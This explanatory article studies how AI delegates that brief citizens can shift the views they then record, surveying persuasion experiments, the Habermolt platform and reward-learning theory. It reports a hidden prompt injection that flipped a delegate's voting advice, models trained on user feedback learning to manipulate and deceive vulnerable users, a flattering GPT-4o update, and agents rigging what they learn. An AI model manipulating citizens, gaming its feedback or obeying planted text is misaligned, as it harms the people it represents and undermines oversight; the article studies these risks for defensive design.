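# Separating what an AI delegate tells citizens from what it learns about them

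## How an AI delegate both informs citizens and learns from them

An AI delegate is an AI system that votes, ranks options or argues in a collective decision on behalf of one citizen. To do this, it has to find out what the citizen thinks, usually through an interview or from past choices. Many designs also have it inform the citizen, with a briefing on the next vote, a summary of a debate or a draft of the opinion it is about to submit. These two jobs interfere with each other. A briefing may change the citizen's mind, and the delegate then records as the citizen's own a view that its briefing helped to produce.

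*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a paper on AI representatives, distinguishes a delegate, who acts as a mouthpiece for constituents, from a trustee, who follows their own understanding of the best action. The distinction comes from an old dispute about what representatives owe the people they represent. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the electors of Bristol in 1774. A delegate's claim to speak for someone depends on how well its actions match that person's views. If the delegate has shaped those views, a good match is much weaker evidence for that claim.

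Three terms help distinguish what the delegate tells citizens from what it learns about them. Exposure is a citizen's contact with anything the delegate says, including leading questions as well as briefings. Baseline views are the views a citizen holds, or would hold, without exposure. An induced shift is the difference between a citizen's views after exposure and the views the same citizen would have held without it. Separating induced shifts from baseline views is hard because nobody can observe both sets of views in the same person.

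### Proposals and first experiments

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) credits the idea to César Hidalgo, who proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018, before language models made it practical. He envisioned software agents that let citizens weigh in on individual policies instead of choosing between whole party programmes. Gudiño-Rosero tested one piece of this on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between random pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and language models trained on some of those choices then predicted the rest. The models predicted better than a rule that assumes every left-wing voter prefers Lula's proposals and every right-wing voter prefers Bolsonaro's. A system like this learns from the volunteers but sends them nothing, so it cannot influence their views.

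Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on each piece of legislation according to its owner's preferences. The owner decides how much freedom the agent has and when to step in. Lavi worries that whoever manipulates the digital media the agents get their information from also manipulates the agents, and suggests that citizens might choose their agent's sources.

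*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a single product that both learns about citizens and informs them. The proxy learns a person's views from voting history and conversation, asks when it is unsure, and advises on candidates and ballot measures. It also supplies background information, so a person who trusts it might skip independent research. More speculatively, it could cast the person's vote. Schneier and Sanders warn that people who come to believe the AI's version of their preferences could lose their own convictions, and that this could create the kind of feedback loop that drives people towards extreme views.

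Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, built a delegate for his own shareholder votes and wrote about it in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. On a contested proposal about Microsoft and human rights, it advised him to vote no, for reasons he recognised as his own. He then hid a message to the AI in the proposal that human readers couldn't see, and the delegate changed its advice to yes. A third party, such as whoever drafts the ballot question, can therefore slant the advice citizens get from a delegate they trust.

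In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew describe how Hall later ran the same exercise with a class of thirty Stanford students. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would be used as a test. In class they then talked to an AI agent about their voting philosophy, and the agent predicted their ten votes. It got 62% right on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Some students let the agent question them, and some argued with it. One asked it to state its assumptions about them, and it gave a principle the student had never put into words. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew write that at times it "felt more like we were letting Claude do the thinking for us."

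That last remark makes the 62% harder to interpret. The students cast their test votes before they met the agent, so if the conversation changed a student's mind and the agent learned the new view, its prediction counted as wrong. The score therefore reflects both poor learning and any effect the interviews had on the students, and ten votes from each of thirty people are unlikely to be enough to separate the two.

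The largest example built so far has the same difficulty. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents interviewed people and then argued for them in a discussion that divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. Across 746 participants, people's preferred allocations changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent represented them and 15.4 when they took part in the discussion themselves. Both figures compare answers given before and after the process, so they include the random variation that occurs when people divide 100% among four priorities twice. The 1.5-point difference between the two processes is better evidence that something in the process changed people's preferences, because each participant went through both in random order.

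### Habermolt, step by step

Habermolt is the best-documented working system in which an agent learns from its user, acts in the user's absence and then reports back. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a public web platform for "AI-delegated deliberation". By May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. A user's views pass through it in seven steps.

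1. Interview. The agent chats with the user, one question at a time, under a prompt that makes learning the user's values its "background job". The system learns here. It also tells, because questions carry a slant. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s: ask a parent how worried they are about children's mental health online and they lean towards the ban; ask the same parent whether the state should decide what teenagers do online and they lean against it. They offer this as an illustration and attach no measurements to it.

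2. Memory. The agent picks out what seems worth keeping and writes it into a free-text document, which it uses in every later deliberation. This is learning too, with a good deal of interpretation in it. The user can open the document and edit it, and a user who does so reads the agent's account of their own politics, which is telling.

3. Opinion. On a schedule the user sets, the agent goes through the open deliberations and joins those for which it rates its memory of the user as sufficient. It then writes two to four sentences in the user's name. The prompt forbids hedging, and it instructs the agent to report that it has no clear position where the memory gives no signal. The user is absent, so the system neither tells nor learns. A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and then a longer interview on the topic comes first, with the same mixture as in the first step.

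4. Ranking. The agents have access to one another's opinions, may propose statements that the whole group could accept, and rank all the candidates from best to worst. The user is still absent.

5. Consensus statement. The platform picks a winner from the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that works from head-to-head comparisons between candidates. A user who reads the winning statement sees what a group of agents, their own included, has settled on. The system tells.

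6. Weekly review email. A language model compares each action the user has not yet reviewed with the stored memory and scores the risk that it misrepresents them. The email leads with the highest score. The system tells, and what it puts in front of the user is the position they are most likely to dispute.

7. User edit. A link in the email opens a page where the user can rewrite the opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. The platform recomputes the consensus, and most corrections also reach the memory. The system learns. When the agent drafts the new version, it tells as well. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union; the agent's new draft conceded the history and kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

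Most users who reach the last step have already been through the two before it, so what the system learns there comes from people it has just addressed. What it tells them also matters. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. The interview group contains only 33 opinions, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but the pattern suggests that the language model's leanings fill in where the memory holds little on the topic. A user who opens the email may then find, under their own name, a view that came largely from the model, and it counts as theirs if they approve it without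 much thought.

Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. The other 83 may have agreed with everything, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys lean towards the second explanation, because people have little reason to check on a representative when the outcome doesn't affect them.

Even the revisions that do arrive are hard to read. Low and colleagues admit that the platform cannot tell whether a user is correcting a misrepresentation or has changed their mind, possibly because of the consensus statements they read. A little algebra shows how much a single edit hides. Put views on a numerical scale and let *b* be the user's view before the interview. The agent records *b + e*, where *e* is its error. Time passes, and two things happen to the user's view. It moves by *d*, the outside drift, which is change with causes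 other than the delegate, such as news or experience. It also moves by *s*, the induced shift. The user now holds *b + d + s*, and corrects the record to match:

*edit = (b + d + s) − (b + e) = d + s − e*

The platform observes only one number, the user's edit, and that number has three causes. An edit of zero is no more informative, because the agent can misjudge the user's view by four points and then shift that view by four points in the same direction, so that the user now agrees with the agent's version.

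Low and colleagues suggest asking users, when they make a revision, whether the agent got them wrong or they have changed their mind. This would be easy and worthwhile. If people answer accurately, it separates *e* from *d* and *s*, but it does not separate *d* from *s*. They note that a preference might change because of the deliberation, something the user read elsewhere, or simply the passage of time. The platform also cannot ignore revisions to be safe, because that would ruin its responsiveness, meaning how quickly and accurately a delegate's actions follow citizens' real changes of mind.

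### Three problems in one loop

The claim that a delegate influences the people it represents can refer to three different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others. To help tell them apart, consider an invented city where 100,000 voters are deciding on a tram line. Each voter has a delegate that votes as the voter wishes, and the same AI model runs all the delegates. Without a briefing, or after a neutral one, 48% favour the line, so the city rejects it and the 52% who opposed it are content. After a slanted briefing that everyone reads, 54% favour the line, so the city builds it and those 54% are content.

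The first problem is that the slanted briefing contaminates the data on voters' views. Anyone who interviews voters afterwards will find 54% in favour of the tram line. Delegates that store these answers will follow them faithfully and vote for a line that the city would otherwise have turned down. An auditor who compares the votes with the stored views will find a perfect match. The contamination also affects later votes, because when a second line is proposed, the delegates will start from a record that shows support for trams. All of this can happen even if the model gains nothing from the shift, as long as delegates learn citizens' views after informing them, as they do in Habermolt.

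Suppose the developer trains the model on the share of citizens who are content with the result. This is a natural thing to reward, and builders already measure something close to it. Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues gave the process with agents 6.9 out of 10 for satisfaction, though nobody trained a model on the ratings. In the tram city, the neutral briefing scores 52 and the slanted one scores 54, so training pushes the model towards the slanted one. This is the second problem, an incentive to influence, which exists when a delegate scores better under its training objective by changing citizens' views. The outcome is worse by the voters' baseline views, since only 48% would have wanted the line, but the reward does not depend on those views.

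The training rewards agreement regardless of what citizens agree on, so it does not favour trams. When a majority decides and everyone votes as they think, the share of content citizens equals the size of the larger camp, so any briefing that enlarges that camp increases the model's reward. A briefing against the line that moved opinion six points the other way would leave 42% in favour and 58% content, and would earn more reward than either of the other briefings.

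*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mechanism in systems that choose what people see online. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them, and a system that learns to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to move its users towards those preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a test for when such an incentive can arise. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. For a single decision, a system can have an incentive to influence something exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the system's action, through that thing, to the reward. In the tram city, the chain runs from briefing to views to contentment. To break it,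 a designer has to stop the briefing from affecting views or stop the changed views from affecting the reward.

Breaking the second link leaves the third problem, side effects. A side effect is an induced shift that the delegate causes while pursuing something else, without being rewarded for the shift. Suppose the developer stops rewarding the tram model for contentment and rewards it only for short briefings. The shortest accurate briefing may give the cost of the line but leave out its effect on bus times, and some supporters turn against the line as a result. The model would have scored just as well if they hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system with no incentive to influence people's views may still affect them systematically. Carroll and colleagues point to simulations in which recommender systems that never plan ahead still influence users in undesirable ways.

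How much side effects matter depends on how easily views change when nobody is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues give political beliefs as a possible example of what they call delicate state, because it is hard to specify which beliefs would be good and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. They also hypothesise that such beliefs are relatively stable under undirected influence, because most people can think critically while facing pressures from many directions. This looks optimistic for a delegate. If one model writes to every voter in a city, its influence comes from a single source, and there is no reason to expect an accidental slant in its briefings to cancel out across 100,000 readers.

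Five designs try to break the loop, and they aim at different parts of it.

| Design | Aimed at | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only from statements made before or without the delegate | Contaminated data | Answers given after exposure stay out of the record |
| Withholding messages from randomly chosen citizens | Contaminated data, side effects | A comparison group makes the induced shift measurable |
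| Penalising induced shifts in training | Incentive to influence, side effects | The score falls as the estimated shift grows |
| Rewarding the delegate as if it had changed nobody's preferences | Incentive to influence | A shift earns nothing, though it can still happen |
| One-way consultation | All three | Information flows in one direction only, so telling and learning cannot feed each other |

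The second design compares the delegate's readers with an unexposed group, citizens chosen at random who do not receive its messages on an issue. If 54% of readers favour the tram line and 48% of the unexposed group do, the briefing accounts for the six-point difference, apart from chance variation, because both groups followed the same news. The comparison is weaker when there is spillover, influence that reaches unexposed citizens indirectly through neighbours, the media or other delegates. If readers persuade enough of their unbriefed neighbours to raise support in the unexposed group to 51%, the comparison shows a three-point effect even though the briefing moved its readers by six points.

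## How far AI systems move the views of the people they talk to

In the invented tram vote, a briefing raised support from 48% to 54%. If a real briefing could shift support by only half a point, designs that separate telling from learning would hardly be worth the trouble. Many experiments have measured how far AI systems move people's views. They ask participants how strongly they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and report the average change in points, whereas the tram example counts people who change sides. The two figures are the same if voters' opinions are spread evenly along the scale, because when everyone moves six points towards support, the 6% who were just short of the midpoint cross it. More people cross if many of them start near the middle, and fewer if most already have firm opinions.

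### Systems told to persuade

In the largest experiments so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinion 9.4 percentage points more than in the control group. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 15.2 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o, one of the models, remained.

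A delegate's briefing looks more like a written message than a debate. Some participants read only a 200-word case for the position. Judging from the reported differences, it moved them by about seven points, compared with ten or eleven for a conversation with the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Reading alone therefore seems to produce most of the effect.

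Giving the model information about the person it was talking to made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. The researchers supplied an opening statement and at most a handful of demographic and political facts, so this doesn't settle how much a long interview would add, but it suggests that a delegate's intimate knowledge of a citizen isn't the main danger. The number of facts the model gave mattered more. Models told to provide information and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, which is a problem for delegates because their briefings are meant to supply facts.

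Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, compared newer models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. On ten UK policy questions, the models moved people by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. When the researchers limited the models to a debater's message length and writing speed, the models still moved people by nearly ten points, but they no longer had an advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an unrestricted AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Some of them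 would have switched anyway, because people near the middle can give answers on different sides when asked twice.

These effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants answered the policy questions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but its length makes it unusually informative, and it shows how much a survey taken minutes after a conversation can overstate the lasting effect.

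Chatbots move firm opinions less. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris with 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Some of the American effect lasted at least a month, according to Scientific American. In similar experiments around elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*. The difference is probably explained at least in part by the fact that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before, and few people have views that settled on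 a local proposal such as a new tram line.

### Drafting, asking and choosing facts

A delegate told to represent someone could change that person's views even though it has no position of its own to argue for, because it drafts opinions for approval, asks questions and decides which facts go into a briefing.

The evidence that AI systems change people's views is strongest for drafting. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side, and it changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

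*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. In one, described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept with the tab key, and a third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. The people who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. That is equivalent to almost 12.5 points out of 100, more than the 9.4 points from an average persuasive conversation. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested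 words, and their opinions moved too.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. People who then saw the AI's slanted suggestions moved towards its side on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. The control group's opinions didn't change, so a general drift in opinion can't explain the shift. Most of the people who saw slanted suggestions thought the AI was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the slant afterwards helped.

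The writing experiments raise the possibility that Habermolt users come to believe the drafts they approve. Nobody knows how far the result carries over, because the participants composed their own essays, whereas a Habermolt user reads a finished draft. Williams-Ceci offers several explanations, with different implications for drafts. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, or infer their attitudes from it. If so, a draft that someone only approves should move them less than an essay. Alternatively, the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily than their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) gives some support to this explanation by reporting that people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate the ones on the screen. A complete draft leaves even less reason to search. An experiment that compared reading,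 approving and co-writing the same opinion would help a designer decide whether to show drafts at all.

Questions are harder to assess because they can change an answer without changing a view. In a 1941 American experiment, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some people whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. Opposition to the speeches was about twenty percentage points higher with "allow". A single word probably didn't change what that many people thought about free speech. Those people would probably have answered differently if they had heard the other wording, and may well do so if asked again next week.

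A delegate that asks only one version of a question still records the answer, even if the wording distorted it. In the algebra of the Habermolt edit, this distortion is at first *e*, the agent's error about the citizen's view. It becomes *s*, an induced shift, only if the question leads the citizen to think along one line and they continue to think that way. A delegate can reduce *e* by asking in several ways and checking that the answers agree, but each further question exposes the citizen to more of the delegate's wording.

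There is less reason to think that questions persuade better than claims. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader asks people about their own experiences and listens without judgement. Models told to use it were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest, human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts did no better than those who led with information. These results concern questions used as a deliberate technique, so they don't show how far an interviewer's accidental slant moves people. That effect remains largely unmeasured for AI interviewers.

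Selecting facts comes closest to what an honest delegate would do every week. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's account and others read one by GPT-4o, which had been asked only to write as a historian and teacher. Both accounts were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.57. When the researchers deliberately gave GPT-4o a liberal slant, the difference from Wikipedia grew to 0.21, about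 twice the difference produced by its default account.

A tenth of a point is small, and the comparison is with Wikipedia, which has its own emphases. The experiment also covered only two events. But the system did shift people's views without being asked to persuade anyone, and fact-checking would not have caught it. David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 *Levers* experiments and the *Nature* paper, similarly told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission" (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

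A model can also introduce slant when it summarises someone else's text. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which language models' summaries changed the sentiment of consumer reviews in 26.5% of cases and affected what readers did. A delegate that summarises a council debate does much the same job. Citizens are likely to be easiest to sway on subjects they know little about. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports an experiment in which people discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, with a chatbot. Those who talked to a biased chatbot, without being told of its bias, moved towards its side more often than those who talked to a neutral one. UW News's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that the biased chatbots often persuaded people by changing how a topic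 was framed.

### Influence that nobody asked for in training

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the slant in GPT-4o's summaries is a side effect. An incentive to influence users would be more worrying, because training would keep strengthening whatever worked. Williams and Carroll (2024) showed how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, using positive feedback from simulated users as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

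Audits that rely on averages could miss this last effect. In a city of 100,000 voters, 2% is 2,000 people. If a delegate persuaded all of them to change sides, total support would move by two points, and a check of a few hundred randomly chosen conversations would turn up only a handful of suspicious ones. The users were simulated, however, so the experiment shows what training can find when vulnerable users exist, but it does not estimate how many real citizens are vulnerable.

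OpenAI later had a milder problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become noticeably flattering, and it afterwards wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped weaken the safeguards against flattery. This makes it more credible that user feedback can distort a deployed system. It is weaker evidence that AI systems change users' views, because a flattering model mostly follows the user's opinion and may only harden it.

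The clearest results with real people come from training openly aimed at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, and raised one small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the training did not reward inaccuracy. A developer who rewarded a delegate for citizens' contentment would be using a much less direct signal, but would collect it from every citizen after every vote.

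Ordinary training can also change persuasiveness. The same experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which differed only in the training OpenAI applied after the initial stage. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about its methods to explain why. Both versions were instructed to persuade, so the comparison measures their ability to do so, not how either would behave when asked for a neutral briefing. Still, a delegate's operator could install a routine update and get a noticeably more persuasive system without having asked for one.

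The simulated users encountered manipulation that had emerged from training, while the real users talked to models instructed to persuade them. Neither case matches that of a delegate. Testing that case would take an experiment that trains a model on citizens' satisfaction, tells it to represent them, and measures any change in real people's views.

### How plausible six points is

Expressing each shift as a share of the length of the researchers' scale puts the results on the tram example's scale. The last column below assumes that support starts at 48%, that voters' opinions are spread evenly along that scale, and that every voter moves by the average amount.

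| What people met | Source | Shift, out of 100 | Tram support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing suggestions with a slant | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | about 12 | 60% |
| An average persuasive conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 9.4 | 57% |
| A 200-word persuasive message | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | about 7 | 55% |
| An accurate summary with the model's default slant | Shu and colleagues | 2.5 | 50.5% |
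| A persuasive conversation, 5–10 months later | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 1.9 | 49.9% |

A shift of six points is therefore plausible if the briefing argues a case and everyone reads it shortly before voting. It is a lot to expect from a briefing that is only uneven in its choice of facts, and it is implausible as the lasting effect of a single contact months before the vote. However, the line would win with a shift of only a little over two points.

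The assumption about where voters stand makes a large difference. Shu and colleagues also report their result as 0.14 standard deviations, which measures the shift relative to how widely opinions vary. If opinions on the tram followed a bell curve, with many people near the middle, that shift would raise support from 48% to nearly 54%, almost all of the invented effect. If the city had split into two hostile camps, the same summary might change hardly any votes. Opinion on a new local question, where few people have settled views, is probably closer to the bell curve.

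The experiments overstate how far a delegate would move people's views. Participants were paid volunteers, and the median conversation in the 2026 experiments took 14 minutes. Someone who opens a weekly email on the bus will spend less time on it. If only half the city reads a briefing, it has to move its readers by twelve points to produce a six-point shift overall. Rival campaigns will also reach the same voters.

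Trust probably has the opposite effect. Nature Asia notes that participants in the *Nature* experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they believed it was politically biased. People seem able to resist an AI they see as an opponent, even though warnings failed to protect them from one that was helping them write their own sentences. A delegate works for the citizen and writes in the citizen's name, so it is likely to meet less resistance than a chatbot that people know is trying to persuade them.

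A delegate can brief the same citizen many times, so shifts in the citizen's views may accumulate. If each month's briefing has the same slant and adds *a* points, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next briefing, the total approaches *a / (1 − r)*. With the 2.5 points from an accurate summary and the roughly 40% that survived a month in the 2025 experiments, the total is about 4.2 points. This estimate is rough because the 40% comes from persuasive conversations and a slant may have less effect as it becomes familiar. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list the effect of repeated conversations as a topic for future research. For delegates, this effect may matter more than the size of any single shift, since a citizen could use the same delegate for years.

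## Learning only from statements made before or without the delegate

An operator can keep induced shifts out of a delegate's records by controlling which statements the delegate learns from. Whenever a citizen says or does something that reveals a political view, the operator also records the time, the source, and what the citizen had already seen from the delegate on that issue. The preference model, the part of the delegate that predicts what the citizen wants, learns only from statements the citizen made before any exposure, or made later but unprompted and independently of anything the delegate told them.

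For one voter in the tram city, the log might look like this:

| Date | What the voter did | Already seen from the delegate | Updates the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Opposed the line in a questionnaire because of its cost | Nothing | Yes |
| 10 March | Approved a drafted opinion in favour of the line | Briefing and draft | No |
| 2 April | Signed a neighbour's petition for the line | Briefing and draft | Unclear |
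| 5 May | Told the delegate she had moved to a street on the route and now wanted the line | Briefing and draft | Unclear |

The rule is weakest in the last two rows. A date can prove that a statement came before a briefing, but nothing in the log can prove that a later statement is independent of one. The neighbour with the petition may have read a briefing too. Moving house is a good reason to change one's mind about a tram, but the voter may know where the stops will be only because the delegate told her. An operator who excludes both statements may miss a real change of mind, while one who includes them may let the induced shift back in.

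The rule limits only what the delegate learns, so the voter can still give it orders. If she tells it to vote yes on this line, it can obey without changing its record of her views on transport. The briefing may then decide this vote, but it won't affect how the delegate votes on the next line. Habermolt has no such barrier between users' corrections and its agents' memory.

### Four ways to apply the rule

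The simplest version is a one-time snapshot: the citizen completes a questionnaire or interview when joining, and the delegate relies on those answers from then on. In a second version, the frozen preference model, the operator trains a model on the snapshot, stops updating it, and uses it to predict the citizen's position on issues the snapshot never covered. This lets the delegate vote on far more questions, but the language model's own assumptions fill in what the snapshot leaves out. A third version takes a new snapshot for each issue, before the citizen has seen any briefing about it.

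The fourth version uses records that people created for other purposes. Gudiño-Rosero built digital versions of Swiss lawmakers from their parliamentary records for 2003 to 2023 and tested them on twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. When the digital versions of a party's lawmakers deliberated, their joint statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly for left-wing and centrist parties. A delegate that didn't exist when the lawmakers spoke can't have influenced what they said. But lawmakers choose their words strategically and vote under party discipline, which distorts the records in other ways.

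Few citizens leave such a record. *InterviewSim* (2026) simulates real people from archived public interviews, which most people have never given. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points to the survey panels and customer data that companies already hold. These cover many more people, but loyalty card data reveals little about what someone thinks of a public project such as a tram line.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

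In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out what it would mean for an agent to have no control over what it learns. Their agent has to discover its goal while already acting on it. The goal is a reward function, a rule that scores everything that could happen. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking earns the child 10 points of reward and medicine earns 1. If the mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

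A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy, meaning no plan for choosing actions, changes the expected result of learning. Let *h* be a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and let *e(h)* be the average of the possible reward functions, each weighted by the probability that the learning process gives it after *h*. The process is unriggable if

*Σ P(h | π) · e(h)*

summed over all complete histories, is the same for every policy *π*. This has to hold from every point in the interaction onwards, as well as from the start.

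*Uninfluenceable* learning meets a stricter standard, because it only uncovers facts that the agent cannot alter. Let *μ* be one way the world might be, including how each person would answer. The process is uninfluenceable if a fixed rule *P(R | μ)* links each possible world to reward functions *R*, so that for every history

*P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)*

summed over all possible worlds. The agent's experience then matters only as evidence about which world it is in. If the child's parents always agree, for instance, asking either of them reveals what both think, and the child can't steer the answer.

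Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected results, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. They use chess to show why the difference matters. An agent wants to win a game in which a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can press a switch that makes it want the other side to win instead. The process is unriggable because the chance that the agent ends up wanting white to win is 50% whether or not it presses the switch. The agent still presses it, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

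In the tram city, suppose a delegate knows nothing yet about a voter. It sends her either the neutral or the slanted briefing, asks for her view, and adopts the answer as its goal. The expected result of learning is

- after the neutral briefing: *0.48 × For + 0.52 × Against*
- after the slanted briefing: *0.54 × For + 0.46 × Against*

The two expected results differ, so learning from statements made after the briefing is riggable. If the delegate asks first, the expected result is 0.48 and 0.52 whichever briefing follows, so learning is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, because no later briefing can change an answer the voter has already given.

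An operator who checked only whether the learning was unriggable could miss serious errors. For example, a briefing could turn 5% of voters against the line and another 5% in favour of it. Support would stay at 48% and the expected result for an unknown voter wouldn't change, but one voter in ten would have a delegate working for the side the briefing talked them into.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares that contained the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one setting, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked, and the agent was treated as undecided until it asked. It learned to take the money and never ask. This scored 4.9 points under the agent's own measure but −0.1 under the parents' answer.

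A delegate could exploit the data rule in a similar way. The rule excludes statements citizens make after a briefing, so a delegate that controls its own schedule could keep an inconvenient answer out of the record by briefing the citizen before asking. The operator therefore has to fix the order and timing of interviews and briefings in advance.

A thought experiment by Armstrong and colleagues shows why a snapshot is safe but goes out of date. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it is told to pursue what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it again can't influence the goal.

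A snapshot corresponds to the first envelope, learning after a briefing to the second, and citizens' current baseline views to the third. The first and third are the same on the day of the snapshot, but they diverge as citizens' lives and the news change independently of the delegate.

Taking a new snapshot for each issue narrows that gap but does not meet the strict definition, because a voter who answers a question about a second tram line may still remember the briefing on the first. Only a snapshot that is never updated is fully safe from the delegate's influence. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and a button for correcting the delegate's record is such a modification.

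### How well early statements predict later views

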